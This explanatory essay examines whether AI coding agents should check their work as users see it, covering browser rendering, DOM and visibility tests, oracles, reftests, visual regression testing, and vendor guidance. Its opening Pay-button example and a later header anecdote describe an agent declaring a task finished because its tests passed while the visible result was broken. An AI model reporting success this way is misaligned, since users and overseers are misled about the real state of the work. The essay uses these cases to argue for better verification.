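# Should AI agents check their work in the form their users perceive?

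## What an agent checks and what a user perceives

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps by writing code, running commands, reading the output and choosing what to do next. Agents now build web pages, charts, documents and machine parts, and some control robots. People see, hear or handle the results, but the agent mostly works with text, such as the code it wrote and the messages its tools return. This text can be correct even when the product is faulty. Researchers and software testers disagree about when an agent should inspect its work in the form people perceive.

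Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to add a "Pay" button to a checkout page. The agent writes the button and a unit test, a short program that checks one piece of behaviour. The test searches the page for a button with the text "Pay", finds it and passes, so the agent reports that the job is done. But customers can't see the button, because the agent put it at the bottom edge of the window, where an existing promotional banner covers it. The test correctly found the button but did not check whether it was visible. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark for models that write web code, lists occlusion (one element covering another because of a wrong stacking order) among eleven common types of front-end defect.

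The agent in this story had only its trace, the textual record of its code, commands, logs, tool replies and test results. The customer had the rendered output, which is what the software produces for a person to see or hear. A screenshot is an image of that output at one moment and one window size. To use one, an agent needs a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The persisted state is whatever remains in files, databases or settings after an action, whether or not the screen shows it. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether the work meets the task's requirements. It may be the agent itself, a test script or a separate model.

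### From source code to the display

A web page is a convenient example because browser makers document how browsers turn code into pixels. *RenderingNG architecture* (Harrelson) lists twelve stages for Chrome, and web.dev's *Understand the critical path* lists eight steps. Only some of these matter for the Pay button.

An agent that reads the source code can confirm that a file contains a button and that the button calls the payment function, but not that the button is ever added to a page. Other code may remove it or never load it.

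The browser builds the DOM, its internal tree of page elements, from the HTML, and scripts may then alter it. The agent's test queried this tree. A DOM query gives exact results for wording, the number of buttons and whether a button is disabled, but an element can be in the tree without appearing on the screen. *WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark for web pages written by models, therefore instructs its judging model to accept hidden text as evidence about the DOM but not as proof that the text is visible. The browser also uses the DOM to build the accessibility tree, a structured description that screen readers use and that many agents read instead of the page. Each entry has a name, a description, a role and a state, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, part of Mozilla's reference for web developers. The Pay button's entry would have the role "button" and the name "Pay" whether or not the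 banner was there.

Next the browser applies the style sheets and computes a final style for every element. Text can now include an element's colour, its opacity and whether a rule hides it, and many tests with "visible" in their name stop at about this stage. Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool, describes its toBeVisible check as a way to learn whether the user can currently see an element. The check looks at the element's display, visibility and opacity settings, its hidden attribute and its parent elements, but not at anything that might lie on top, so the Pay button passes. Tools also define "visible" differently. A fully transparent element fails Vitest's check, but the *Auto-waiting* page in the documentation for Playwright, a widely used browser-automation tool, states that an element with zero opacity counts as visible. A log line that reads "button visible" is therefore hard to interpret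 without knowing which tool wrote it.

Layout gives each element a size and a position. An agent can get these numbers with little computation. Chrome for Developers' *RenderingNG deep-dive* notes that the browser answers most such queries without updating all its rendering data, so geometry is available as text before any new pixels exist. Coordinates show whether a button has no size or lies outside the window. They also show that a button and a banner overlap, but not which is in front. Many unit tests can't check layout this way because they run in jsdom, a simulated browser that doesn't render visual content or compute layout, and returns zeros for many layout properties.

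Tests in a real browser can miss the banner too. In a feature request to Playwright's developers, *Extend isVisible/toBeVisible API to include overlap detection*, the GitHub user acsbendi (2025) placed a small green box partly behind a larger brown one. The small box passed both the visibility test and the viewport test, which checks whether an element is in the part of the page that the window shows. According to the request, even a fully covered element may pass the visibility test. Two people in the discussion, including acsbendi, had at first assumed that the viewport test would detect the overlap. Playwright defines an element as visible if it has a non-empty box and no style rule sets its visibility to hidden. The definition in *ElementHandle.isVisible() method*, from the rival tool Puppeteer, is nearly the same.

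When the browser paints, it creates an ordered list of drawing instructions, and that order puts the banner over the button. A text-based check can still catch the fault at this point if it queries which element is on top. MDN's *Document* entry on elementFromPoint describes a method that returns the topmost element at given coordinates. At the centre of the Pay button, it returns the banner. Playwright runs a similar test before it clicks, to make sure that no other element would capture the click. The agent's test would have failed if it had clicked the button in a real browser instead of only finding it.

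This query returns the element that would receive a click, which is usually but not always the one the user sees. According to MDN, the method skips any element whose style tells the browser to ignore the pointer. If the banner has that style, the query returns the Pay button and an automated click goes through, while the customer still sees only the banner. If a transparent layer covers the button instead, the customer can see the button but can't press it. The workaround that acsbendi posted can also miss something that covers part of an element, because it tests only the centre and a point near each corner.

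In the raster stage, the browser turns the drawing instructions into pixels, and characters become shapes. Usually the shape matches the character. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent that browses live websites from screenshots, reports sites that store rare character codes in the DOM and supply a font that draws them as digits. A program that reads the DOM gets gibberish where a person sees a number. On one site, the disguised characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they were the value the agent needed.

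Finally, the graphics processor draws the finished frame on the display. No text query returns how that frame looks to a person on a particular phone. A screenshot comes much closer, but it records only one window size and one moment. According to web.dev, browsers render a page repeatedly as fonts and images arrive, which can shift the layout after the first picture. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* that a screenshot also shows the innermost pieces of a layout but hides the containers that hold them, so the page's layout in a narrower window has to be guessed.

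### How a check knows the right answer

Suppose the agent takes a screenshot of the checkout page and sees a tidy page with a banner at the bottom. To recognize this as a fault, it must know that a button belongs where the banner is, and the screenshot does not contain that information.

Testers call the general difficulty the test oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. In their definition, an oracle may judge anything an observer can discern about a system, including the values on an output device and the contents of a database, so the problem is the same for pixels and for text. They compare real oracles with a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, which nobody has in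 practice except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle passes some faulty work (a missed fault), and an incomplete one rejects some correct work (a false alarm). The test that looked for "Pay" in the DOM was unsound as a check on what the customer sees. Papers on agent verifiers often call a missed fault a "false positive", because the verifier wrongly returned "success", while papers on visual testing use the same phrase for a false alarm.

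Barr and colleagues sort oracles by their source. Somebody may have specified the right behaviour in advance, such as that the Pay button must be in view on a phone when checkout opens. A tester may also derive it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, as in comparison with approved screenshots. Testers can recognise some faults with almost no specification, because a crash is wrong in nearly any program. When none of these sources is enough, a person has to judge from unwritten expectations. The survey collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, of which 317 concerned specified oracles and only 56 concerned what to do without an automatic one.

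Agents that test software often start without a specification. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 defects in 20 web applications and gave agents only the running application and a general instruction to explore and report faults. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5.5, missed 27.4% of the defects although it had reached nearly all of them. Across the agents in the study, failures after reaching the right screen included not triggering the faulty behaviour, not working out what should have happened, and not recognising a wrong result as wrong. Only some of these are failures of perception. Without a specification, an agent can still judge a page by the page's own style. *ScreenProof* (2026) trains a model to point out elements that break that style, with no reference image. This could expose one button in the wrong typeface, but it seems a poor way to find a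 missing button, since the rest of the page can be consistent without it.

### When the trace is enough

The following condition is a way to frame the question, not a result from the testing literature. Let s be the program's state, including its stored data. Let T(s) be the trace that the agent's checks leave in that state, and let R(s, e) be what a user perceives on device e. Checking T is enough for a requirement only if T(s) determines whether R(s, e) meets it.

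A trace T settles a requirement if, whenever two states leave the same trace, the requirement holds for what the user perceives in both or fails in both. Otherwise, the agent can't always tell from the trace whether the requirement holds. In the Pay button example, the test log is identical whether the banner lies over the button or underneath it. If the agent adds a query for the topmost element, the two traces differ and this pair is no longer a counterexample. What T settles therefore depends on the checks the agent ran, and better text checks can widen it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the agent still needs an oracle to read the trace correctly.

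Three requirements on the same checkout page come out differently.

*The order total is correct.* Two items at $20 and $15 with $5 for delivery must come to $40. A test can read the total from the page's text and compare it with a separate calculation. Unless the site uses a font that disguises its digits, users see the same total that the test reads, whatever their device. T is therefore enough, and a screenshot would add only a chance of misreading the number.

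*The total is legible on a phone.* Here the answer depends on e. The total can be clear on a laptop but run into the text next to it on a narrow screen, with the same test log in both cases. An agent could also measure font size, contrast and overlap, each of which would rule out some bad cases, but the log described so far does not show whether the requirement is met.

R fails for the claim "The order was saved." The page may display "Thank you for your order" whether the database accepted or rejected the record, so the customer can't always tell from the page if the order was saved. The agent has to query the database, and the reply becomes part of its trace. Sometimes a later screen reveals the fault. Wang and colleagues label a defect "far" if the screen where the user triggers it looks fine and the symptom appears only elsewhere, as when the order is missing from the customer's history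 the next day.

*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) measured how closely text lists of the elements on app screens match the screens themselves. Its pixel audit hid each listed element in turn and checked whether the screenshot changed. On 240 screens with 10,571 elements, hiding 10 of them changed nothing, and hiding another 79, all low-contrast text, changed the picture only faintly. One of the authors also compared 15 screens with their lists by eye and found no invisible item listed, no visible item missing and no wrong text. Lists of this quality nearly meet the condition for what is on the screen, but not necessarily for whether it is legible, as the 79 faint elements show.

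There are three positions on how an agent should check its work. The first is that it must look at the rendered result. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many bugs in web applications appear only once a browser renders the code, and that textual unit tests and static analysis alone cannot find them. The second is that an agent should rely on text and program state wherever it can, because those checks are exact and repeatable, while a model looking at a picture may misread it. The third is that the kind of evidence should depend on the requirement being checked. For example, the verifier in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a screen as evidence of what text is visible, but reads the file to check whether the text was saved.

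## How software teams test what appears on screen

All three positions have precedents among human developers, who automated checks of rendered pages long before language models could write code. Browser makers developed much of the practice, because a fault in a browser's drawing code can make any web page display incorrectly.

### From lists of positions to images

By 2005, the developers of Gecko, the engine that lays out and draws pages in Mozilla's browsers, had automated tests that compared the coordinates of every box on a page. These tests raised false alarms when the engine's internal tree changed without affecting the page. They also missed faults in stacking order, clipping and image decoding, which can occur without moving any box. *Visual Regression Tests* (O'Callahan, 2005) describes a program that instead draws each test page to an image file and compares the images from two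 versions of the browser.

Image comparison works only if a browser draws the same page identically every time, and Gecko did not. O'Callahan ran 1,300 test pages repeatedly, with extra logging, until two runs differed, then traced the difference to its cause. Some differences came from animated images, and others from a font library that sometimes picked slightly different shapes for the same letter. An uninitialised variable occasionally misaligned table borders, and on some displays the colours in a picture depended on how quickly the network delivered it. After the repairs, all 1,300 pages came out the same on every run, and a full run took about 130 seconds. Several of the causes were real bugs, so an unstable picture can be worth investigating even when nobody can see the difference.

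Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, still has tests that write out its layout as text and compare the position and size of each box with a stored list. According to Chromium's *Writing Web Tests*, developers should use such a test only for behaviour that no other kind of test can cover. Whenever the engine's internal tree changes, somebody has to recheck every stored list, and many of the lists are wrong because people didn't want to do that.

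### Two pages that must look alike

David Baron of Mozilla came up with the reference test, or reftest, which needs no stored picture. It consists of two pages, written differently, that a correct browser must draw identically. In a small example from Chromium's guide, the test page lists A, B and C and uses an HTML attribute to number them backwards. The reference page has an ordinary list whose items are explicitly numbered 3, 2 and 1. If the two pictures differ, the browser has probably got the attribute wrong.

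Browser makers share a large collection of tests that compare screenshots, and web-platform-tests' *Reftests* describes the procedure. The testing program loads a page, waits until the page and its web fonts have loaded and the browser has finished drawing, then compares a screenshot of the page with one of a reference page. A "match" test passes only if every pixel in an 800 by 600 window is the same, while a "mismatch" test passes only if the screenshots differ.

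Mozilla's tests had the browser draw two pages afresh and compared them, rather than comparing a new picture with a stored one. Baron (2006) explained why in *Layout Engine Visual Tests (reftest)*. A stored picture is valid for only one platform and configuration, and it goes out of date when developers deliberately change a default font or the look of form controls. Such a change affects both freshly drawn pages, so it cancels out in the comparison.

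Mismatch tests are useful where nobody can easily write an exact reference. Baron's example is justified text, whose word spacing is hard to reproduce by hand, but which a test can easily require to look different from left-aligned text. A mismatch test would also have caught the fault on the checkout page. If the shop's agent had taken one screenshot with the Pay button and another with the button hidden, the two would have been identical because the banner covered the button completely, and the test would have failed. The pixel audit in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* used the same principle. Such a test needs no approved picture, but it can't show that the button looks right.

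Critics of reference tests pointed out that a bug might break the test page and the reference page in the same way. O'Callahan (2008), in *Reftests*, conceded this but replied that it only reveals a missing test, one where the test page uses the broken feature and the reference page does not. This is a good answer for a single feature but a weaker one for code that every page depends on. For example, a browser that drew everything upside down would still pass most match tests.

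For a few features, testers can't write an independent reference page. The thickness and position of an underline depend on the browser, font and platform, so no page can show the correct line without underlining something. Testers can partly work around this by first establishing that underlining a few words works, then using those words as the reference for underlining a whole block.

O'Callahan also resisted adding tolerances for differences too small to see. Where a few pixels were bound to vary, Mozilla's developers preferred to cover them with the same opaque element on both pages. Mozilla's bug tracker records that tolerances were later added to the shared tests. A test's author now sets limits on the largest difference in any colour channel and the number of pixels that may differ. For a known small flaw, Mozilla advises making these limits as tight as possible. If the flaw always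 changes exactly eight pixels by one colour level, the author enters exactly those numbers. The test then fails if the flaw gets worse. It also gives an unexpected result if the flaw is fixed, so the developers know to remove the exception.

Even for testing a browser, Chromium's guide ranks JavaScript assertions, which can for example read an element's computed style, above every other kind of test because they are faster, more reliable and easier to debug. Reference tests come second, for things such as painting that assertions can't check, and tests against stored pictures come third. This ranking is close to the view that the evidence should depend on the requirement, but with a clear preference for text.

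### A second browser as the reference

Another browser can take the place of the reference page. If Firefox and Chrome draw the same page differently, there may be a fault in the page or in one of the browsers. *XBIDetective* (Grewal, Graham and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier tools built on this idea, most of which combine screenshots with DOM analysis. X-PERT detects inconsistencies between browsers. XFix then edits the page to remove them, and it resolved a median of 93% of the inconsistencies X-PERT reported. X-Diag looks for the cause, such as a style property that one browser doesn't support, and 89% of the causes it identified were correct.

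Two browsers rarely produce identical pixels, since they may draw text differently. Janus, a tool for finding browser bugs, instead compares each browser's pictures of an HTML file before and after a change to the file. The change should alter the picture in all browsers or in none, so a disagreement suggests a bug. Janus found 31 rendering bugs that did not crash the browser, and developers have fixed eight of them.

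Older tools have struggled mainly with changing content. An image carousel may show one slide in Firefox and the next in Chrome, which looks like an inconsistency. Reading the DOM doesn't fully solve this, because interactive elements change the DOM too. It can also miss what a script draws on an HTML canvas. Grewal and colleagues, several of whom work at Mozilla, take five screenshots of a site at one-second intervals and overlay them so that moving parts blur. A vision-language model identifies advertisements and moving elements before looking for real differences. On 1,695 websites, their tool correctly ignored changing advertisements but had trouble with pop-ups and elements that changed on every reload.

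Comparing how browsers display a page also can't reveal a fault they share. Firefox and Chrome would both show the banner over the Pay button, because the page's code places it there.

### Comparing a page with an approved picture

Few teams that build websites could write a second version of every page. They more often use visual regression testing, which compares a new screenshot with a baseline image, a screenshot of an earlier version that somebody has approved. The simplest comparison is a pixel diff. Let B be the baseline image and N the new screenshot, both W pixels wide and H pixels high. A pixel counts as changed if its colours in B and N differ by more than a threshold t. The test fails if

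changed pixels / (W × H) > r

where r is the share of pixels that may change. In an example configuration in Vitest's *Visual Regression Testing*, t is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and r is 1%. Vitest has no default for r, because a suitable value depends on the content, the test environment and what the team will accept. For parts of a page with a lot of text, its developers suggest 10%.

A page of 1280 by 720 pixels has 921,600 pixels, so a tolerance of 0.1% allows 921 of them to change. If an icon of 24 by 24 pixels goes missing, at most 576 pixels change, or 0.0625% of the page, and the test passes. If a line of text moves one pixel to the right, a letter such as "l", drawn as a vertical bar ten pixels high, loses ten dark pixels on its left and gains ten on its right, so 20 pixels change. Forty-seven such letters change 940 pixels, and the test fails, although hardly any user would notice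 the shift.

A stricter tolerance doesn't help much. Any limit low enough to catch the missing icon would also fail the page when 29 of those letters moved by one pixel. A looser tolerance hides larger faults. At 1%, up to 9,216 pixels may change without failing the test, so a banner could cover a Pay button of 120 by 40 pixels (4,800 in total) and the page would still pass. The pixel count doesn't show which pixels matter. *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that pixel diffs flagged nearly all harmless changes in its set of web pages, with or without a tolerance.

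Cropping the screenshot makes small changes easier to detect. If the missing icon belongs to a toolbar of 400 by 48 pixels and the test captures only the toolbar, the same 576 pixels make up 3% of the image and the test fails even at a tolerance of 1%. Cropping also excludes unrelated changes elsewhere on the page, which is why Vitest's developers recommend testing single components. However, separate screenshots of components don't show how they line up with each other.

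### Keeping the picture still

A page changes while it loads, so the testing program has to decide when to take the screenshot. Vitest takes one and compares it with another taken a moment later. If they match, it treats the page as stable. If not, it takes another and compares it with the previous one, until two in a row match or the time runs out. This deals with most loading spinners and short animations. But a page can stop changing while it waits for a slow server, and two identical screenshots of a half-empty page would pass as stable. Vitest's developers therefore also advise waiting for specific events, such as the arrival of the fonts or the end of a loading indicator.

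To reduce other sources of variation, testers switch off animations and set a fixed window size. They replace dates, user names and other changing data with constant values, or mask those regions so that the comparison skips them. Fonts cause the most trouble, because Windows, macOS and Linux draw text differently. Vitest puts the browser and the operating system in each baseline's file name, so that it never compares a picture from a Mac with one from Linux. Its developers also recommend running all visual tests in one controlled environment, such as a container. Unless they are testing the text itself, Chromium's developers often use Ahem, a font designed to look the same on every platform.

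These measures reduce false alarms by making the tested page less like the one people use. If a tester masks the customer's name, the test can't reveal that a long name runs into the Pay button.

### When the same page looks different

These precautions do not remove all variation. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although the code has not changed. Pei, Sohn and Papadakis (2026) studied the visual form of this problem in *An Empirical Study of Web Visual Flakiness*. They searched 489,926 commits (recorded code changes) from 31 open-source web projects for words such as "unstable" and "intermittent", and separately for words such as "CSS" and "layout". Two of the researchers examined the commits found by both searches and kept 144 genuine cases. A similar search of Chromium's issue tracker added 118, for a total of 262. The searches would have missed cases that developers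 described in other words.

Of these cases, 59.9% were structural, meaning that elements were missing, late or in the wrong place. The other 40.1% were stylistic, meaning that the right elements were in the right place but their appearance varied. Structural cases were more common in the web projects (70.1%) than in Chromium (47.5%). Pei and colleagues also classified the developers' repairs for the 144 cases from web projects.

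| What varied | Share of the 262 cases | Most common repair in the web projects |
|---|---|---|
| An action came before or after its element was ready | 23.7% | Add a delay (26 of 50) |
| An element was missing, late or incomplete | 22.5% | Coordinate the element with the event that uses it (23 of 34) |
| Elements moved or overlapped | 13.7% | Use a grid or similar layout system (6 of 17) |
| The browser applied style rules differently | 30.5% | Make the style rules compatible (33 of 35) |
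| Fonts or style sheets arrived late | 9.5% | Load them in advance or cache them (4 of 8) |

Some of these problems were in the software itself rather than its tests. In one project, a text box was supposed to be ready for typing as soon as the user chose "Edit", but sometimes the user had to click again. The developers added a five-millisecond delay before the command that selects the box. Delays accounted for 31 of the 144 repairs. A fixed delay is a guess about how long other machines will need, so it seems less dependable than making an action depend on the state of its element, as 38 repairs did.

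Pei and colleagues conclude that visual changes are more prone to flakiness than other changes, but their figures only weakly support this. Across all the projects, the median rate was 3.7 flaky commits per thousand visual commits and 0.8 per thousand other commits. But many projects had only a handful of flaky commits, and in the 14 projects with at least ten, the medians were 2.3 for visual commits and 2.4 for others.

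### Scripts that find buttons by their picture

Pixel diffs compare pictures but don't operate the software. *Sikuli* (Yeh, Chang and Miller) presented a tool from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that uses small screenshots to direct the mouse and keyboard. *GUI testing using computer vision* (Chang, Yeh and Miller, 2010) applied the idea to testing. A script for the checkout page would contain pictures of the Pay button and the confirmation message. The tool searches the screen for a region that resembles the first picture, clicks on it and waits for the second to appear. If a banner covers the button, the search finds nothing and the test fails. The script needs no access to the program's code, so it works on almost any software that appears on a screen.

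In *Visual GUI testing in practice*, Alégroth, Feldt and Ryrholm (2015) followed two Swedish makers of safety-critical software as they converted more than 300 manual test cases into scripts of this kind. The companies could automate all the suitable cases. The researchers describe nine defects that the scripts found, including five that testers with long experience of the manual versions had not known about. They also recorded 58 problems with the method. *Maintenance of automated test suites in industry*, a study at Siemens and Saab, found that writing new scripts took more work than maintaining existing ones.

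Spotify adopted Sikuli in 2011 because its application lacked the internal connections that other testing tools required. It used Sikuli for several years, then abandoned it in most projects. In *On the long-term use of visual gui testing in industrial practice*, Alégroth and Feldt (2017) interviewed five employees about the reasons. Sikuli's image recognition was fairly reliable. One employee estimated that it failed eight times in about 10,000 searches over a day, although an interviewee also said that even rare failures are a problem for a team that wants every test to pass.

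Keeping the pictures up to date was harder. Each version of the application drew its text and icons a little differently, so one design change could require new pictures for every platform. The login test also went through Facebook, which changed its pages without notice, and one employee recalled a period of doing nothing but updating the pictures for that test. Lists of songs and albums were also difficult to test, because search results changed from day to day, leaving no fixed picture to look for, and Sikuli's text recognition was too unreliable to read the titles.

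Spotify replaced most of these scripts with hooks in the application's own code that let a test read the program's state as data. For example, a test can read the unique identifier of each song on an album, add the songs to the user's collection and confirm that the same identifiers appear there. The new tests run faster and need no pictures. Three employees rated both methods on their ability to find defects, and all three rated the hooks equal to or better than Sikuli. But the hooks operate beneath the visible interface. One employee said, "we do not notice if the client is upside down". Spotify also removes the hooks before release, so the version it tests differs slightly from the one customers receive.

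The study had few participants and covered one company, whose application changed constantly. Still, it is a rare case in which the same team tried both kinds of evidence for years. The team stopped checking the interface visually because the pictures took too much work to maintain, even though the employees knew what they would miss.

### Who decides whether a difference is a fault

Commercial services try to reduce false alarms by ignoring differences that don't matter. Of the three that Zhang and colleagues describe, Applitools Eyes takes the context of a change into account, Percy filters out common rendering artefacts and Chromatic compares single components. All three are proprietary, and Zhang and colleagues note the lack of public evaluation of such tools. A buyer therefore can't look up what share of real faults they find (their recall) or how often they raise false alarms.

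It is also hard to say in general which differences are harmless. For their own set of test pages, Zhang and colleagues sorted changes into 37 types and counted small changes in colour and font size as noise. That is sensible for most pages, but a slightly paler grey can make small print unreadable, and a company may care about the exact shade of its logo.

Comparing pictures also cannot show whether a change was intended. One of the pairs of pages shows a university's navigation bar with and without the link "Degree Programs". The second picture is the same whether a developer removed the link on purpose or by accident. So a person usually reviews each flagged difference and either approves it as the new baseline or rejects it as a fault. Vitest can replace all changed baselines with a single command, but its developers advise against doing this automatically for every proposed change. In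 the setup they suggest, a person starts the update by hand on a separate branch of the code, and the system records that person as a co-author of the new pictures.

Human approval works only when there are few differences to review. If a team has 500 baselines and 1% of them raise a false alarm on each run, every run produces five false alarms. If a real visual fault appears once in ten runs, the reviewer sees 50 harmless differences for each real one, and may well start approving them without looking closely. Zhang and colleagues report that reviewing such differences takes substantial time at every release.

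Teams respond in ways that weaken the test. They raise the tolerance, which Vitest's developers recommend when a diff shows only a few changed pixels around the text. They mask more of the page, leave wrong baselines in place as some Chromium developers did, or drop the method as most Spotify teams did. Vitest's developers also suggest running visual tests separately, so that screenshot mismatches don't hide other failures. This keeps the other tests useful but makes the visual ones easier to ignore.

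### New work has no approved picture

Visual regression testing relies on somebody having already looked at the page and approved it. It therefore suits an agent that changes the code behind a finished page without meaning to alter its appearance. The old screenshots show what the page should look like, and any difference needs an explanation.

An agent that builds something new has no baseline screenshot to compare against. When Vitest finds no baseline, it saves the current screenshot as one and fails the test with a message to review the screenshot before the next run. If the shop's agent reruns the test without that review, the test passes, because the page matches a baseline that already shows the banner over the Pay button. When a developer later moves the banner, the test will fail and report the repair as an unexpected change.

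## The case for checking the rendered result

When nobody has approved an image of a new page, an agent may have little to go on except its own passing tests. People who favor checking the rendered result don't accept those tests as proof that the page works. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, "I never trust any feature until I've seen it running with my own eye." The Qwen Team (2026) reached a similar view while training Alibaba's language models to write web pages. The team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that "mechanical pass/fail tests no longer suffice" once people care how a page looks and responds.

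### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) set out the reasoning behind this position in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, which is about where to put functions such as error checking in a computer network. Their end-to-end argument is that some functions can work "completely and correctly" only with the knowledge and help of the application at the endpoints. A partial version at a lower level of the system may improve performance, but it can't replace the one at the endpoints.

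Their main example is a file sent from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk, the network carries it in packets, and B writes it to its own disk. A disk fault, a copying mistake, a memory error, a lost packet or a crash could damage it on the way. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these threats. So B reads the file back from its disk, calculates a checksum (a short number that depends on the contents) and sends it to A. If it doesn't match the checksum of the original, A starts again. This comparison catches damage from any step, even one that nobody suspected.

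A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology verified every packet on each hop between gateways, so programmers there assumed that their data was safe. But one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied within its own memory, where no check applied. The swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

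The Pay button failed in much the same way, because the banner covered it at a stage the agent never checked. Saltzer and colleagues also describe how the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement when a message reached its destination. This was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving program had acted on the message. A passing DOM test similarly confirms that the button is on the page, but not that a customer can use it.

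The argument applies only partly to screens. It still shows that checks on earlier stages can't by themselves guarantee what a person sees. But a new page usually has no original to compare with, as a file transfer does, and a model looking at a picture can miss errors, while a good checksum almost never does. The screenshot also comes from the agent's browser, with the agent's fonts and window size, so it is close to what the user sees but may not match it exactly.

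The endpoint also depends on the requirement. Saltzer and colleagues compare a live telephone call with a recorded message. In a call, a short gap does less harm than a delay, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. A person playing a recording can't ask, so accuracy matters more. They therefore call the argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule. If the shop's customers must be able to see the Pay button, the endpoint is the customer's screen. The endpoint is the database if the shop must have saved the order, and the "Thank you" page is then only an intermediate acknowledgement.

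Early checks are still useful when an agent also checks the rendered result. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred. A file of n packets then arrives whole with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 packets but 0.004% for 1,000. Resending the whole 1,000-packet file after each failure would take about 23,000 attempts on average, so it is better to resend lost packets individually along the way. Similarly, an agent saves time if a quick test catches a misspelled function name before the agent opens a browser.

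### Faults that appear after the code is written

Source code alone often doesn't show how a page will behave. *VideoVIBE* (2026), a benchmark for generated websites, includes a condition in which a model must diagnose faults from the code alone. Its instructions warn that static source may not be enough to determine behaviour that depends on the browser, the server, the network, timing or the user's actions. The checkout page could have several faults of this kind.

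A style rule that an agent adds can be overridden by an older one. When two ordinary CSS rules conflict, the browser applies the more specific one, comparing the number of identifiers first, then classes, then element names. Suppose the agent adds a rule that makes anything of class "pay" green, but an older rule makes every button inside the element with the identifier "checkout" grey. Only the older rule includes an identifier, so a "pay" button inside that element stays grey. Both rules are valid, and the browser reports no error. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model edit pages for their benchmark, the most common failure was an edit that the model made in the HTML but that did not show properly in the picture.

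In *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model changes styles without seeing the page. Their browser extension condensed a site's style sheets, asked a small language model for extra CSS to make the site more accessible, and added the result to the live page. An evaluator checked the page before and after the change against 18 requirements, such as contrast, text size and visible keyboard focus. In 100 trials, with five models on twenty sites, 24 changes improved the page and 20 made it worse. The models tended to improve the typography and damage properties that depend on how the page looks.

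Wanscher and colleagues conclude that the missing component was a check of each edit against the rendered page. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of not seeing the page. The models also had only 7 to 14 billion parameters and received at most about 20,000 characters of the site's CSS, so some of the harm may have come from rules they weren't given.

Browsers normally place blocks one below another, so making one block taller pushes down everything beneath it. Suppose the bottom of the Pay button is 700 pixels down a 720-pixel-high window. If the agent adds a 60-pixel delivery notice above the button, its bottom edge moves to 760 pixels, leaving it partly or wholly out of view. The agent didn't edit the button's code, so a reviewer reading the change has no particular reason to think of the button.

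If the server can't find an image file, the HTML is still correct, but the user sees a blank space or a broken-image symbol. A missing font is harder to notice, because the browser substitutes another. If the substitute's letters are 10% wider, a label 115 pixels wide grows to 126.5 and no longer fits a 120-pixel button. *Bowerbird* (2026), which studies agents that build websites from design images, reports that a different font configuration alone changed the height of pages. The researchers therefore kept the fonts the same for every screenshot, but an agent working under those conditions won't see how its page looks on a phone without the font.

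An order table with a fixed width of 600 pixels looks fine on a laptop, but on a phone 375 pixels wide, the last 225 pixels lie beyond the edge of the screen, and they may contain the prices. In a similar example from the software consultancy SSW's advice to developers, an agent changes a page header, sees that the code compiles and reports that it has finished, but a reviewer then finds the header overlapping the navigation menu on a phone. To catch such problems, *Bowerbird* compares its static pages with designs at widths of 1920, 1024 and 375 pixels.

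*Canvas, 3D and chart output.* A canvas is a blank surface on which a script draws. The DOM records the canvas element and its size but not the drawing, so a DOM query returns the same result whether the drawing is right or wrong. For example, the query would not detect month names that overlap under a sales chart, or a 3D product viewer that shows an empty rectangle because its camera points away from the shoe. The agent can still check the numbers it passed to the drawing code. Charts in SVG, a format that describes shapes as page elements, are easier to inspect because their bars and labels appear in the DOM.

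### What companies and practitioners advise

In its guidance for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic advises, "Give Claude a check it can run: tests, a build, a screenshot to compare." Without such a check, the agent stops when the work looks done to it, and the user has to find the mistakes. Anthropic also recommends asking for evidence, such as test output or a screenshot of the result, instead of accepting a claim of success. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* calls verification its most effective tip, though this refers to verification in general, not only screenshots.

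An Anthropic training course gives more specific guidance for work on interfaces. The developer gives Claude a browser or screenshot tool and a mock-up of the intended design. Claude implements the page, takes a screenshot, compares it with the mock-up and adjusts the code, normally for two or three rounds. The mock-up partly solves the oracle problem because it shows Claude what the page should look like. According to Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026), members of the Claude Code team have Claude run a sequence of checks on their own changes. Claude reviews the code for bugs, simplifies it, then builds and runs the application to observe the change. If the change affected the interface, Claude also compares it with written design guidelines.

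Many teams have no mock-up. SSW advises taking screenshots at the same desktop and mobile widths before and after the change, with the first set serving as the baseline.

OpenAI gave its coding agent, Codex, more kinds of evidence. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that spent five months building an internal product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. Codex produced code faster than people could test it, so the team connected the agent to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which developer tools use to inspect and control Chrome. Codex could then navigate the application, take screenshots and read snapshots of the DOM. It captured the state before and after an action, watched for runtime events, applied a fix, restarted the application and repeated the test until the run was clean.

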